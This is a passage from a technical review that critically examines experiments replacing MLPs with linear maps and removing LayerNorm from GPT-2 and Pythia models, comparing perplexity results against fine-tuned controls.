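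Replacing any single MLP in GPT-2 Large with a linear map raises the loss by at most 0.036 nats. The row for GPT-2 Medium omits layer 0, where Balogh calls the replacement catastrophic in the preprint's introduction but gives no figure. He also writes that every model has middle layers where the replacement degrades performance by less than 4%, but the smallest degradation among the layers he tested in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B was about twice that.

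The 513% rise in perplexity for Pythia-2.8B is 1.8 nats of loss, and part of it may come from the fit. Pythia adds no position vectors to the residual stream, and its MLPs run in parallel with attention, so the first MLP receives only the normalized embedding of the current token. It therefore has one possible input per vocabulary entry. Ten thousand tokens of Wikipedia probably contain two or three thousand distinct ones, and each output of the linear map has 2,561 coefficients to fit. Least squares predicts new inputs worst when the number of coefficients is close to the number of distinct examples. In the narrower Pythia models, which have fewer coefficients, perplexity rose by 10% to 27% at the same layer. Balogh describes a sharp threshold in scale between 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, but we would need to refit the map on a few hundred thousand tokens to tell whether the threshold comes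 from the model or the fit.

GPT-2 and Pythia both use GELU, so the activation function can't explain the gap between them. Balogh suspects the cause is Pythia's parallel layout, in which the MLP doesn't receive the output of the attention in its own block. Whipp found the same contrast between GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, which have equal width and depth. Replacing the second MLP with a linear map raises perplexity by 1.1 points in GPT-2 Small and by 63 in Pythia-160M. He concludes that an MLP's linearity depends on training, not architecture. But the two models differ in layout, position encoding and training data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

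### The cost per token and the gate

An average of 2% could mean a small cost on every token or a large one on a few. Balogh computed the difference in loss at each position,

$$\delta=L_{\text{linear}}-L_{\text{MLP}}.$$

At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median of $\delta$ is 0.003 nats and the 95th percentile is 0.45 nats. The worst 5% of tokens therefore add at least $0.05\times0.45=0.0225$ nats to the average. Replacing the MLP in any one of layers 2 to 15 raises perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%, which is an increase of 0.016 to 0.025 nats in average loss. The worst 5% of tokens therefore account for roughly the whole increase, and the changes on the other tokens nearly cancel.

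A $\delta$ near zero shows only that the surrogate's error barely affected the prediction, though Balogh reads it as a sign that the MLP was nearly linear on that token. If the model gives "York" a probability of 0.99 after "New" and the surrogate lowers this to 0.985, then $\delta$ is 0.005, however badly the surrogate approximates the MLP there.

He also trained a gate that chooses between the surrogate and the MLP at each position. The simplest gate is a logistic regression on the MLP's input, with 1,025 parameters in GPT-2 Medium. It learns to separate the half of the positions with the lower $\delta$ from the rest. Larger gates did no better overall. With such gates, 25% to 56% of positions in GPT-2 models could go through the surrogate at one layer while perplexity increased by less than 1%.

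This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a gate that picked 40% of positions at random would raise perplexity by roughly 40% as much as full replacement does. For a layer where full replacement raises perplexity by 2%, that is about 0.8%. Balogh gives no perplexities for random routing, and his gates are only slightly better than chance. Given one position from each group, they rank the two correctly 54% to 61% of the time.

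The gated model did better than the original at 4 of 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium and 11 of 36 in GPT-2 Large. Balogh takes this as evidence that the full MLP overfits at those layers. The largest improvements in perplexity are 0.10% and 0.25%, or 0.001 and 0.0025 nats. Chance could easily produce these improvements, because each is the best result from several gate designs and many layers, measured on a text of 12,000 tokens and reported without error bars. He also switched on the gates at all 23 layers at once and estimates that this saves 21% of the arithmetic in a forward pass, but his summary of that test doesn't include the resulting perplexity.

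His negative result about the gate is more convincing. At first the gate seemed to separate function words such as "the" from content words. He then listed 221 tokens that consistently needed the MLP at layer 12 in one set of Wikipedia articles and measured the same tokens in other articles. The correlation between the two sets of measurements was 0.04, and more than a quarter of the tokens that reappeared did better with the surrogate than with the MLP. So a fixed list of words that can skip the MLP won't work. His claim that context supplies the whole signal is less well supported, because at layer 12 a gate given only the token's embedding ranked 56.8% of pairs correctly, against 57.5% for one given only the rest of the vector.

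### Why a cheap replacement need not mean a linear MLP

Suppose that replacing an MLP with a linear map costs 0.02 nats. If deleting the MLP costs 1 nat, the linear map does 98% of the MLP's work. If deleting it costs 0.03 nats, the map does a third of the work, and the low cost mostly reflects how little the MLP contributed to the loss. One could report

$$\text{share recovered}=1-\frac{\Delta L_{\text{linear}}}{\Delta L_{\text{deleted}}},$$

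but Balogh never deletes an MLP. He does acknowledge that a small MLP output can make a layer look linear. Razzhigaev and colleagues report something that fits this explanation. In the blocks that scored as most linear, they could either substitute a linear approximation or remove the block entirely, and neither affected the loss significantly.

Whipp gives the clearest example of linear maps replacing nonlinear MLPs with only a modest increase in perplexity. He tested two layers of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with SwiGLU MLPs. On held-out text, the fitted maps explained only 4% to 7% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs, hardly better than a constant. Yet swapping them in raised perplexity from 19.8 by only 2.9 to 5.1 points, or 15% to 26%. Judged by perplexity, these MLPs look moderately linear. The 4% to 7% probably understates how linear they are, because the maps did worse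 than a constant on the typical output entry, which a linear fit wouldn't do with enough data. The comparison between variance explained and perplexity still holds, because he measured both with the same maps.

A linear map can also explain most of an MLP's output variance and still be a poor replacement for it. In llama-160m, a small model with SwiGLU, a linear map explains 96% of the variance in the first MLP's output, but replacing the MLP with it raises perplexity from 41 to 117. The missing 4% evidently matters a great deal to later layers. Explained variance can also mislead because a few output directions may have far more variance than the rest. In the third MLP of GPT-2 Small, the linear fit explains 99.6% of the total variance but only 16% for the median output entry, because nearly all the variance lies along one direction that is easy to predict.

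Balogh writes that in middle layers the linear map captures more than 96% of the MLP's effect. He doesn't report the variance explained, and the figure seems to be 100% minus the rise in perplexity. In Whipp's fits for GPT-2 Small, the middle MLPs are the least linear in the model, with linear maps explaining 22% to 40% of the variance in layers 5 to 9. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Balogh worked with the larger GPT-2 models, but they make it risky to infer variance explained from the change in perplexity, or the reverse.

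As a deletion baseline, *Variance Is Not Importance* reports that skipping the last MLP of Mistral 7B, which uses SwiGLU, raises perplexity by 3.05 points. Replacing that MLP with its average output raises perplexity by 4.51 points. Replacing the whole last block, attention included, with a linear map raises it by only 1.71 points, so the map preserves useful computation that is lost when the MLP is skipped or averaged. This is the most linear block the paper lists for Mistral. A linear map explains 93% of the variance in its contribution, compared with 17% for the first block.

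Other layers may also hide part of the damage from making an MLP linear. Rushing and Nanda found that later components often make up for a missing attention head, and they might do the same for a missing GELU. If two MLPs compute overlapping features, a model can lose the nonlinearity of either one with little harm, but not of both. A test that replaces one layer at a time can't detect this redundancy.

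There is little evidence that linear maps can replace SwiGLU MLPs without raising perplexity much. Balogh tested none. Whipp's replacements at layers 0, 1, 3 and 10 of llama-160m raised perplexity by about 185%, 46%, 97% and 21% respectively, much more than nearly all the GPT-2 replacements in the table. Whipp's models are small, though. A layer-by-layer survey of a large SwiGLU model, comparing the perplexity increases from deleting and replacing each MLP, would be more useful than further work on GPT-2.

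### Replacing many layers

Balogh simultaneously replaced 12 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 MLPs, those in layers 4 to 15, with linear maps. Replacing any one of them alone raised perplexity by at most 2.5%, so if these increases simply multiplied, the total increase would be at most $1.025^{12}-1$, or 34%. Perplexity actually rose by 246%, which corresponds to a loss increase of about 1.24 nats rather than at most 0.30. Brief fine-tuning reduced the perplexity increase to 72%.

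This pattern could arise because layers compensate for one another or because errors accumulate. Each surrogate was fitted on undistorted inputs but receives inputs that earlier surrogates have distorted. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports that replacing five Mistral blocks in succession raised perplexity by 151 points from a baseline of about 11, and attributes the increase to such errors. Refitting each surrogate on the inputs it actually receives could separate the two explanations, since any remaining damage would suggest lost compensation.

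He then replaced the same twelve MLPs one by one, from the middle outward. After each replacement, he kept the surrogates frozen and fine-tuned the rest of the model for 50 steps on a corpus of about 20,000 tokens.

| MLPs replaced | Perplexity compared with the original model |
|---|---|
| 1 | −8.8% |
| 2 | −9.3% |
| 3 | −7.5% |
| 4 | −4.4% |
| 5 | 0.0% |
| 6 | +4.8% |
| 8 | +20.6% |
| 12 | +71.9% |

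Replacing the MLPs in sequence gives the same final result as replacing them simultaneously, but it shows that most of the damage comes from the later replacements. Balogh says that the first five replacements did no damage and that the nonlinear MLPs in the middle of the model were "actively harmful".

### Whether the removed nonlinearity was harmful

The baseline in this series is a poor comparison because the original GPT-2 Medium was not fine-tuned on Wikipedia, while every other model in the table was, and the test text is also from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning alone would have improved the score. Balogh did not run a fine-tuned control with all its MLPs intact for this series. If such a control had done only as well as the best model in the series, at −9.3%, then five replacements would have worsened the score by about 10%.

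He did run one for a longer experiment. He replaced the MLPs in layers 10 to 13, which raised perplexity from 22.98 to 27.09. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps on up to 118 million tokens of Wikipedia then lowered it to 20.64, 10.2% below the original. The comparison after further training was as follows.

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.98 | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, all MLPs intact | about 19.6 | −14.8% |
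| Four frozen linear layers | about 19.9 | −13.5% |
| Four layers with a gated mixture | 19.00 | −17.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did better than fine-tuning with four of the 24 MLPs replaced by linear layers, so removing the nonlinearity didn't help. More interesting than the headline result is how little harm it did, since the gap was about 1.5%, which is surprisingly small.

Only the gated version beat the control. It freezes the fine-tuned model and trains 262,000 gate parameters for another 3,000 steps, so that each of the four layers outputs a weighted mixture of the surrogate and the MLP. The surrogate has 64% of the weight on average. The gated layers still contain the nonlinear MLPs, and the gates depend on the input, which adds a nonlinearity that the original lacks. The result therefore doesn't prove that the benefit comes from linearization, as Balogh claims it does. Showing that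 the linear part is responsible would require a control with similar gates and no surrogate, such as gates that only scale each MLP's output. The margin over ordinary fine-tuning is 3%, apparently from a single run.

Whipp included the missing kind of control in his own experiments, and it changes the interpretation there too. Replacing the second MLP of GPT-2 Small with a linear map raised perplexity by 0.77 points. After he fine-tuned only that map on Wikipedia text for 200 steps, perplexity was 6.92 points below the original model's 64.25. Fine-tuning the original MLP in the same way lowered perplexity by 20.70 points, so perplexity with the tuned linear map is 32% higher than with the tuned MLP. Some of this gap is due to size, since the map has an eighth of the MLP's parameters.

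Razzhigaev and colleagues found that small models performed better on benchmarks when they were pretrained with an extra loss term that made their layers less linear.

Balogh's results on LAMBADA, a set of passages from fiction, are a further reason for doubt. The model with four linear layers ended up with perplexity 38.6% higher than the original's, and the gated one 19.7% higher. His table shows that LAMBADA perplexity was already 36.7% higher right after he inserted the surrogates, before any fine-tuning, which was twice the rise on Wikipedia text. This contradicts his explanation that fine-tuning on Wikipedia caused the increases. The likelier explanation is that a linear map fitted to Wikipedia imitates the MLP poorly on fiction.

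Whipp found that the share of variance a linear map explains in each layer is much the same for encyclopedia articles, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 between the texts' layer-by-layer profiles. But he fitted new maps for each, and an MLP can be equally close to linear on two kinds of text while needing a different map for each.

### What a linear map misses

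There is a case in which one can calculate the best linear map from the weights alone. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and derive the polynomials that best approximate an MLP, with versions for gated MLPs as well. For an ordinary MLP, their formulas imply that the best linear map has the weight matrix

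$$W^*=W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathbb E[\phi'(a)]\big)\,W_1.$$

This is the MLP's Jacobian with the slope of every hidden unit replaced by its average over inputs. How well it works depends on how much the slopes vary. For a single ReLU unit, one can work out the share of the output's variance that the best straight line and the best quadratic explain:

| Average input, in standard deviations from zero | How often the unit is on | Straight line | Quadratic |
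|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 97% |
| −1 | 16% | 37% | 80% |
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 35% |

A unit that is on half the time is mostly linear in this sense, even though its input keeps crossing the bend, but a unit that is rarely on is not. Balogh suggests that MLPs are nearly linear because GELU is close to a straight line over most of its range, but this explanation covers only units that stay on one side of the bend. If many hidden units in GPT-2's middle layers are rarely on, that would help explain the low shares Whipp measured there.

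Belrose and Rigg tested their approximations on a small ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits. At the end of training, a quadratic approximation still explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the linear approximation grew much worse while the quadratic one held steady. They interpret this as a phase in which the network learns to use products of pairs of inputs. Their test inputs came from a Gaussian mixture designed to resemble the digits, and they leave transformers to future work, so the 95% figure is weak evidence about language models.

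In language models, quadratic terms have so far added little. Whipp took the best linear map for each of 36 MLPs in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and llama-160m and trained a small layer of products to predict what the map missed. The median gain was less than one percentage point of variance, the largest was 13, and the gain didn't correlate with how much variance the map had left unexplained. Even the SwiGLU MLPs, which multiply two projections of their input, mostly didn't benefit. However, the layer could use products along only 16 directions, while an MLP of this width has 3,072 hidden units, each with its own quadratic term, so the result rules out only a simple quadratic remainder. Large remainders also occur in models that aren't trained to predict the next word. In *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022), a linear map left 30% to 60% of the variance in BERT's feed-forward terms unexplained.

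Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They report that MLPs in Pythia models are mostly linear when one describes their inputs and outputs in terms of features. They trained one sparse autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output, each with 32 active features, and penalized the derivatives between the two sets of features to encourage each output feature to depend on few input features. They then varied one input feature, held the others fixed and recorded how one output feature responded. Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to a threshold and straight beyond it, and 2% were neither. When they reduced an input feature by 1, from a typical value of 2.5, the derivative correctly predicted the size of the change in the output feature in 97.7% of cases.

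These numbers are compatible with Whipp's. A single feature out of 32 makes up a modest part of the input, so changing it barely moves most hidden units along their activation functions. The slopes can still differ between tokens, in which case no single linear map fits them all. A function can also be linear in each feature separately without being linear in all of them together, as with the product $x_1x_2$. Farnik and colleagues found more straight lines with their penalty than with ordinary autoencoders, so their choice of features accounts for some of the linearity. Since the penalty pushes derivatives toward zero, many of the lines are presumably almost flat.

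The experiment does support using gradients for changing one feature at a time in an MLP with GELU. Farnik and colleagues didn't apply the method to gated MLPs, though they expect the extension to be easy. The curves may look different there, since a SwiGLU unit is roughly quadratic whenever its gate is open.

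## Removing LayerNorm from trained models by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning compensates far better for removing LayerNorm than for replacing MLPs with linear maps. When Balogh replaced twelve of GPT-2 Medium's MLPs this way, fine-tuning repaired only part of the damage. Heimersheim, and later Baroni and colleagues, replaced every LayerNorm scale in GPT-2 with a constant while fine-tuning the model. The resulting LN-free models predict ordinary text almost as well as models that keep LayerNorm. It is less clear what this implies about the original GPT-2, because the fine-tuning also changed how the models work.

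### The procedure

Baroni and colleagues call the replacement FakeLN:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+\beta.$$

FakeLN differs from LayerNorm only in the divisor $\bar\sigma$, the average of the tokens' own scales over a batch of text. If a token's scale is 12 and the average is 10, FakeLN returns a vector 20% longer than LayerNorm would (before the gain and bias). Since $\bar\sigma$ is a constant, FakeLN is affine, and one can merge all of it into the next weight matrix.

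GPT-2 Small has 25 LayerNorms, two in each of its 12 blocks and one before the unembedding. Both papers split the LayerNorm before attention into two copies, one for the queries and keys and one for the values. The split doesn't change the model's output, but it lets the researchers replace one copy while the other still normalizes its input. This makes three replacements per block plus the final one, or 37 for GPT-2 Small.

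The schedule of Baroni and colleagues runs as follows, where a step is one update of the weights on about half a million tokens of OpenWebText (a public collection of web pages):

1. Fine-tune the intact model for 20 to 50 steps.
2. Replace the LayerNorm before the MLP in the first block, train for two to four steps, and go on to the next block until the last.
3. Do the same with the query-key copies.
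4. Do the same with the value copies, with three to six steps between replacements.
5. Replace the final LayerNorm and continue training.

| | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 355 million | 774 million | 1.5 billion |
| Replacements | 37 | 73 | 109 | 145 |
| Step of the last replacement | 104 | 188 | 534 | 722 |
| Steps in total | 300 | 500 | 600 | 800 |
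| Tokens in total | 157 million | 259 million | 310 million | 413 million |

The XL model has twelve times as many parameters as the small one but needed only 2.6 times as much text. Baroni and colleagues infer from this that the method could scale to larger models. The whole procedure took 1.5 hours of GPU time for the small model and 26 hours for XL.

The order comes from Heimersheim, who noticed that the value copies were more sensitive than the query-key copies and that training was more stable when he removed them later. He computed his averages in advance, but the lengths of the residual stream vectors drift during fine-tuning, so an average from the start of the run may be wrong several hundred steps later. Baroni and colleagues therefore recompute $\bar\sigma$ on every batch and fix it only when they make the replacement. For the two larger models, they smooth it with a running average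 over recent batches.

Because first tokens have much larger scales, Heimersheim gave them a separate constant in every block. He did the same for end-of-text tokens, but only in the value copies, where it was necessary. Near the end of the run he removed these exceptions, so every token had the same constant.

Baroni and colleagues have no such exceptions. They add a second term to the training loss that penalizes uneven scales:

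$$L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[(\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2\big].$$

The expectation covers every position, but the target $\hat\sigma$ is an average that leaves out first tokens and end-of-text tokens. The penalty therefore pulls the scales of these unusual tokens toward those of the ordinary ones. Suppose a first token's scale is 100 above the target and all the others match the target. With $\lambda=0.1$, the value for GPT-2 Small and Medium, that one token adds $0.1\times100^2/1024$, or about 1, to the average loss of a 1,024-token sequence. This is a third of the ordinary loss, so fine-tuning strongly pushes the model to shorten that token's vector. The penalty applies only just before the unembedding, since everything the layers write to the stream ends up there. It fell quickly at the start of fine-tuning, so the models soon learned to keep their scales even.

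### Why the scales can't all go at once

Replacing every LayerNorm scale with a constant in the same step destroys GPT-2 Small, probably because nothing then corrects errors in the residual stream's length. Suppose the stream enters a block 20% too long and every later layer adds to it in the same direction. With LayerNorm, the layers' outputs have their usual length, so the stream is only 4% too long by the time it should have grown to five times its starting length. With constants, the stream stays 20% too long to the end of the model if the outputs grow in proportion to the inputs.

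Scaling errors also change the attention weights. If queries and keys are both 20% too long, the scores are multiplied by 1.44. A score gap of 2 between two tokens becomes 2.88, which raises the weight on the higher-scoring token from 0.88 to 0.95. The layer's output then has the wrong direction as well as the wrong length.

The error is far larger at the first token, whose oversized value vector reaches every later position because so many heads attend to that token. The other two kinds of replacement are less exposed to this problem. In the query-key copy, the softmax keeps the attention weights between 0 and 1 whatever the scores are. In the MLP copy, the error stays at the first position until an attention head moves it to a later one. This would explain why the value copies are the most sensitive, and why end-of-text tokens needed their own constant only in those copies.

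Removing many scales in the same step doesn't always ruin the model. In one run, Heimersheim replaced all 36 scales inside the blocks at step 50, but kept the exceptions for first and end-of-text tokens until step 200 and the final LayerNorm until step 300. The model recovered, but its loss never fell below 3.1, while an ordinary fine-tuned model reached 2.989. Baroni and colleagues report that in later experiments they removed all the MLP copies, or all the query-key copies, in a single step. Only the value copies always needed gaps between removals. The total collapse seems to depend on treating first tokens like all others, or on removing the final LayerNorm too early, and not just on the number of scales removed.

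The loss can spike even when LayerNorm is removed gradually. In Heimersheim's experiments, it sometimes rose to about 20 after a replacement before coming back down. Baroni and colleagues saw the largest jumps when replacing the MLP LayerNorms. They replaced these first, so the jumps may reflect the model's initial adjustment to constants more than any special importance of the MLP's LayerNorm.

### Loss compared with a fine-tuned control

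Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned each model with its LayerNorms intact, to separate the effect of removing LayerNorm from that of extra training. These controls used the same number of steps and the same learning rates, but no auxiliary loss. The table gives the losses in nats on held-out text from OpenWebText and on a filtered version of The Pile, a much more varied collection that includes code and court documents.

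| Model | Original, web | Control, web | LN-free, web | Original, Pile | Control, Pile | LN-free, Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On web text, all four LN-free models do better than the original GPT-2, but fine-tuning on OpenWebText improves predictions on OpenWebText whether or not the model has LayerNorm. The controls, which kept LayerNorm during fine-tuning, improved by 0.067, 0.025, 0.014 and 0.025 nats more than the LN-free models, from Small to XL. Removing LayerNorm therefore raises perplexity by 6.9%, 2.6%, 1.5% and 2.6%. Without the controls, the results might suggest that LayerNorm had been hurting the models' predictions, as Balogh concluded about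 the MLPs in the middle of GPT-2.

On The Pile, the bias is in the opposite direction, because fine-tuning on web text makes GPT-2 slightly worse on other text. Baroni and colleagues report an increase in loss of 0.03 to 0.1 nats there, but they compare against the best model at each size, which is always the original. Compared with the controls, removing LayerNorm increases the loss by 0.065, 0.063, 0.009 and 0.017 nats. For GPT-2 Large, fine-tuning alone accounts for nearly all of the rise from 2.435 to 2.516.

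Removing LayerNorm appears to degrade the two larger models less, but this isn't good evidence of a trend. The comparison has only one released model per size, and the schedule, learning rate and auxiliary loss weight all change with size.

Heimersheim had found a smaller gap for GPT-2 Small. After 1,000 steps, or about 490 million tokens, his LN-free model had a loss of 3.014 on web text and his control had 2.989, a gap of 0.025 nats. His best LN-free model, trained with a decreasing learning rate, reached 3.000, and the control with the same learning rates reached 2.966, a gap of 0.034. Both gaps are well below the 0.067 in the later paper. The different test texts can't explain this, since the original GPT-2 Small has almost the same loss on both (3.095 and 3.101).

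Heimersheim trained on three times as many tokens, but this may not be the reason either. Baroni and colleagues expected longer fine-tuning to close the gap, but the LN-free models and the controls both kept improving, and the gap stayed about the same. They take this as a sign that LayerNorm gives a small benefit that further fine-tuning can't replace.

The procedures also differ in ways that could affect the results. Heimersheim spread the replacements in his 3.014 run over 650 steps, while the later schedule for GPT-2 Small takes 84. His run with 36 simultaneous replacements suggests that replacing too many at once can do permanent damage. But his slowest schedule took 1,840 steps and still ended 0.032 above a control of similar length. The auxiliary loss might also account for some of the difference, because it trains the small model to keep its scales uniform at the expense of predicting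 text. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time.

Heimersheim uses published scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training, to estimate that a 0.05 nat increase in loss is equivalent to shrinking a model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. He considers this difference significant by modern standards and doesn't expect anyone to remove LayerNorm from a commercial model, but his aim was to make a model that is easier to study.

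He also tested the models on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model must pick the most sensible of four endings to a short description. The LN-free model with the loss of 3.014 scored 29.5% and its control 29.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so GPT-2 Small can barely do this task with or without LayerNorm, and the small difference is weak evidence about whether LayerNorm matters for harder tasks.

### Exploding gradients and extreme losses

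The final losses don't include failed runs. Baroni and colleagues report that the training loss could jump on some inputs and never recover. Gradients often exploded, either in a single step or in a cascade over several steps, and most often during the removal of the value copies. An early version without the auxiliary loss worked for GPT-2 Small but not for larger models. Even with the auxiliary loss, the Large and XL models needed a lot of compute-intensive tuning. In Heimersheim's runs with a decreasing learning rate, the loss began to rise again near the end, long after he had removed the last LayerNorm, and he couldn't explain why.

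The released XL model has a more serious fault. On the unfiltered Pile, its mean loss is 130.2 nats, compared with 2.47 for the control and 10.8 for uniform guessing. But its median loss is close to the original model's (1.09 compared with 1.01), and the range containing 99.9% of token losses is also similar.

Three of the 10,000 test sequences produce almost all of the excess loss. They contain about 3,000 of the 10.2 million test tokens, so their average loss must be around 400,000 nats per token. Baroni and colleagues found individual losses of up to 5 million nats.

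Each sequence contains tokens or combinations of tokens that were missing from the fine-tuning text, such as a tab or a form feed (an old page-break character) after a line break. In one sequence, which is computer code, the loss is 51 nats on the first tab and then fairly normal for a while. It later jumps from 11 to about 600,000 between two neighbouring tokens and stays in the thousands or higher. Presumably the residual stream vector at some position grew extremely large, and attention heads at later positions read from it.

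The final LayerNorm would have prevented losses of this size. If we fold its gain into the unembedding and ignore the bias, the difference between the logits of tokens $a$ and $b$ is

$$(w_a-w_b)\cdot\hat r\ \le\ \|w_a-w_b\|\,\sqrt d,$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are rows of the unembedding matrix and $\hat r$ is the normalized stream, which always has length $\sqrt d$. In GPT-2 XL, $\sqrt d$ is 40. The weights thus set an upper limit on how confidently the model can be wrong, whatever happens in earlier layers. With a constant in place of the scale, a stream that is 10,000 times too long gives logit differences that are 10,000 times too large.

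Baroni and colleagues filtered The Pile to exclude sequences with tokens that never occurred in their sample of OpenWebText. This makes the comparison on ordinary text fairer, but some of the excluded tokens are common in The Pile. The tab character alone occurs more than four million times in a million samples. Most sequences with such tokens don't cause severe failures, even in the XL model. A milder form of the problem seems to affect GPT-2 Large, whose LN-free version is 0.127 nats worse than its control on the full Pile but only 0.009 nats worse on the filtered one.

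Failures like these are easy to miss when judging whether a model needs an operation. An operation that rarely matters has little effect on the median loss, and filtering the test text can remove the cases where it does matter. Fine-tuning on a broader collection of text that includes tabs and form feeds might well prevent these failures, but it wouldn't restore the limit on the logits.

### First tokens, attention sinks and confidence

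Removing LayerNorm also changes the first token's residual stream vector. In the LN-free GPT-2 Medium, its length stays between 300 and 500 in every layer, close to the length at other positions, instead of jumping to about 3,600. The auxiliary loss encourages this directly, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in experiments without it. When vectors are not rescaled before the next layer uses them, the ordinary training loss is apparently enough to discourage one about ten times longer than the others.

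Researchers have linked these long vectors to attention sinks, but most of the sinks remain after the extra length disappears. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention falls only from 55% to 45%, whereas a much larger drop would be expected if the length itself attracted the attention. The confidence intervals (53% to 58% and 42% to 49%) don't overlap, so the decline is probably real, but fine-tuning alone could have caused some of it, and Baroni and colleagues give no figure for a control.

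This is less surprising given that, in the original model, LayerNorm divides out the length of the first token's vector before any head computes a key from it, so the heads can respond only to its direction. A very long vector can still help indirectly, because later layers' outputs are too small by comparison to change its direction much. But a vector of normal length can also point in a direction that many queries favour, as long as the layers don't write much else to that position. The sinks that remain in the LN-free model presumably work this way.

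Without the final LayerNorm, the length of the residual stream vector also affects the predictions. A vector that is 20% longer gives logits that are 20% larger, so logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 4.8, 2.4 and 0, and the probability of the first token rises from 0.87 to 0.91. Training can therefore lower the loss on an easy token just by making its vector longer, and any unwanted variation in length also changes the model's confidence.

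The LN-free GPT-2 Medium is overconfident, with an average entropy 12% below the original's. Losing the strongest confidence neurons can't explain all of this, because disabling the top three in the original model lowers the entropy by only a little over 3%. The rest of the drop must come from many weaker neurons or from something else.

The same three-neuron test had a different result in GPT-2 Small. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the neurons in the control, its entropy fell to that of the LN-free model, about 2.785. The LN-free model's loss was still about 0.06 nats higher, almost the entire gap between the two on the filtered Pile. So the three neurons may account for the difference in average confidence at this size, but LayerNorm must contribute to GPT-2 Small's predictions mostly in some other way.

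The largest model is hardly overconfident at all on ordinary text:

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Control | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| LN-free | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.025 |

Baroni and colleagues describe all their LN-free models as significantly overconfident. The LN-free GPT-2 XL is slightly more confident than the original, but the control, which was fine-tuned with LayerNorm kept in place, is more confident still. For this model, fine-tuning therefore explains the drop in entropy, and removing LayerNorm seems to have partly reversed it. The calibration error rises only from 0.022 to 0.025. GPT-2 XL is extremely confident only on the rare sequences where it fails completely.

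### What the removal proves

In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the September workshop version, they write instead that models can perform comparably without LayerNorm at inference. They narrow the claim again in the 2026 conference version, which is titled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* and whose abstract limits the conclusion to "these models", meaning GPT-2.

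The later wording is better, and not only because the models are small. Fine-tuning shows that a model close to GPT-2 can work without LayerNorm, but GPT-2 itself can't, as Heimersheim stresses in a footnote. Training with LayerNorm doesn't push a model to keep its vectors at even lengths, because the next LayerNorm will correct them anyway. Fine-tuning with constants does, so the weights change to make the lengths more even, and the LN-free model no longer needs the correction.

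The confidence neurons are a more specific example of this. They keep their distinctive weights in the LN-free models but lose their effect. Someone who studied only the LN-free model would conclude that these neurons do nothing, which is false of the original model.

The experiments are still strong evidence that GPT-2 does not rely on LayerNorm as a nonlinearity for much of its computation. In principle, LayerNorm can separate classes that no linear map can. If GPT-2 used it this way for anything important, the attention and MLP layers would have had to learn replacements within 157 to 413 million tokens of fine-tuning, with a final loss increase of 0.01 to 0.07 nats on web text. That could happen, but more likely there was little to replace. In Balogh's experiment, making just four of GPT-2 Medium's 24 MLPs linear raised perplexity about 1.5% above that of a fine-tuned control. Making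 all 49 LayerNorms in the same model affine raises perplexity by 2.6%. The two experiments use different texts and amounts of training, so the comparison is rough.

Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using an LN-free model as a stand-in for GPT-2, because the two models' internals are similar but not identical. Findings about how attention heads copy names probably carry over to GPT-2, but findings about first tokens, confidence or unusual inputs may not.

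On the slides for their 2026 paper, Baroni, Khara and colleagues list as open questions whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia, why the LN-free models are overconfident and what causes the instability. RMSNorm itself should pose no new difficulty, since it performs the same division, but the gated MLPs usually used with it might. When the gates are open, a SwiGLU MLP is roughly quadratic in its input. With a constant in place of the RMSNorm denominator, a residual stream vector that is 20% too long would therefore produce an MLP output about 44% too long. An error in length stays roughly the same from layer to layer in GPT-2 but could grow in a Llama-style model. That would make the removal harder to stabilize, even if the division were no more necessary in the finished model than in GPT-2.

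## Models built without one of the operations

Researchers who fine-tune LayerNorm out of GPT-2 start from weights learned with normalization. Another test is to leave an operation out for most or all of training, so that every weight can adapt to its absence. If the model then predicts as well as an ordinary one, a transformer of that size doesn't need the operation. An ordinary model may still rely on it heavily, because the two models can reach similar predictions in different ways. If the model predicts worse, it may lack a nonlinearity that its predictions require, or it may have trained badly because the operation also keeps activations and gradients at a manageable size.

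### Replacing normalization with tanh

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replace every normalization layer with a function they call Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta.$$

The gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ work as they do in layer normalization, and $\alpha$ is a single learned number per layer. DyT acts on each entry of the vector separately, so it doesn't need to compute a mean or standard deviation.

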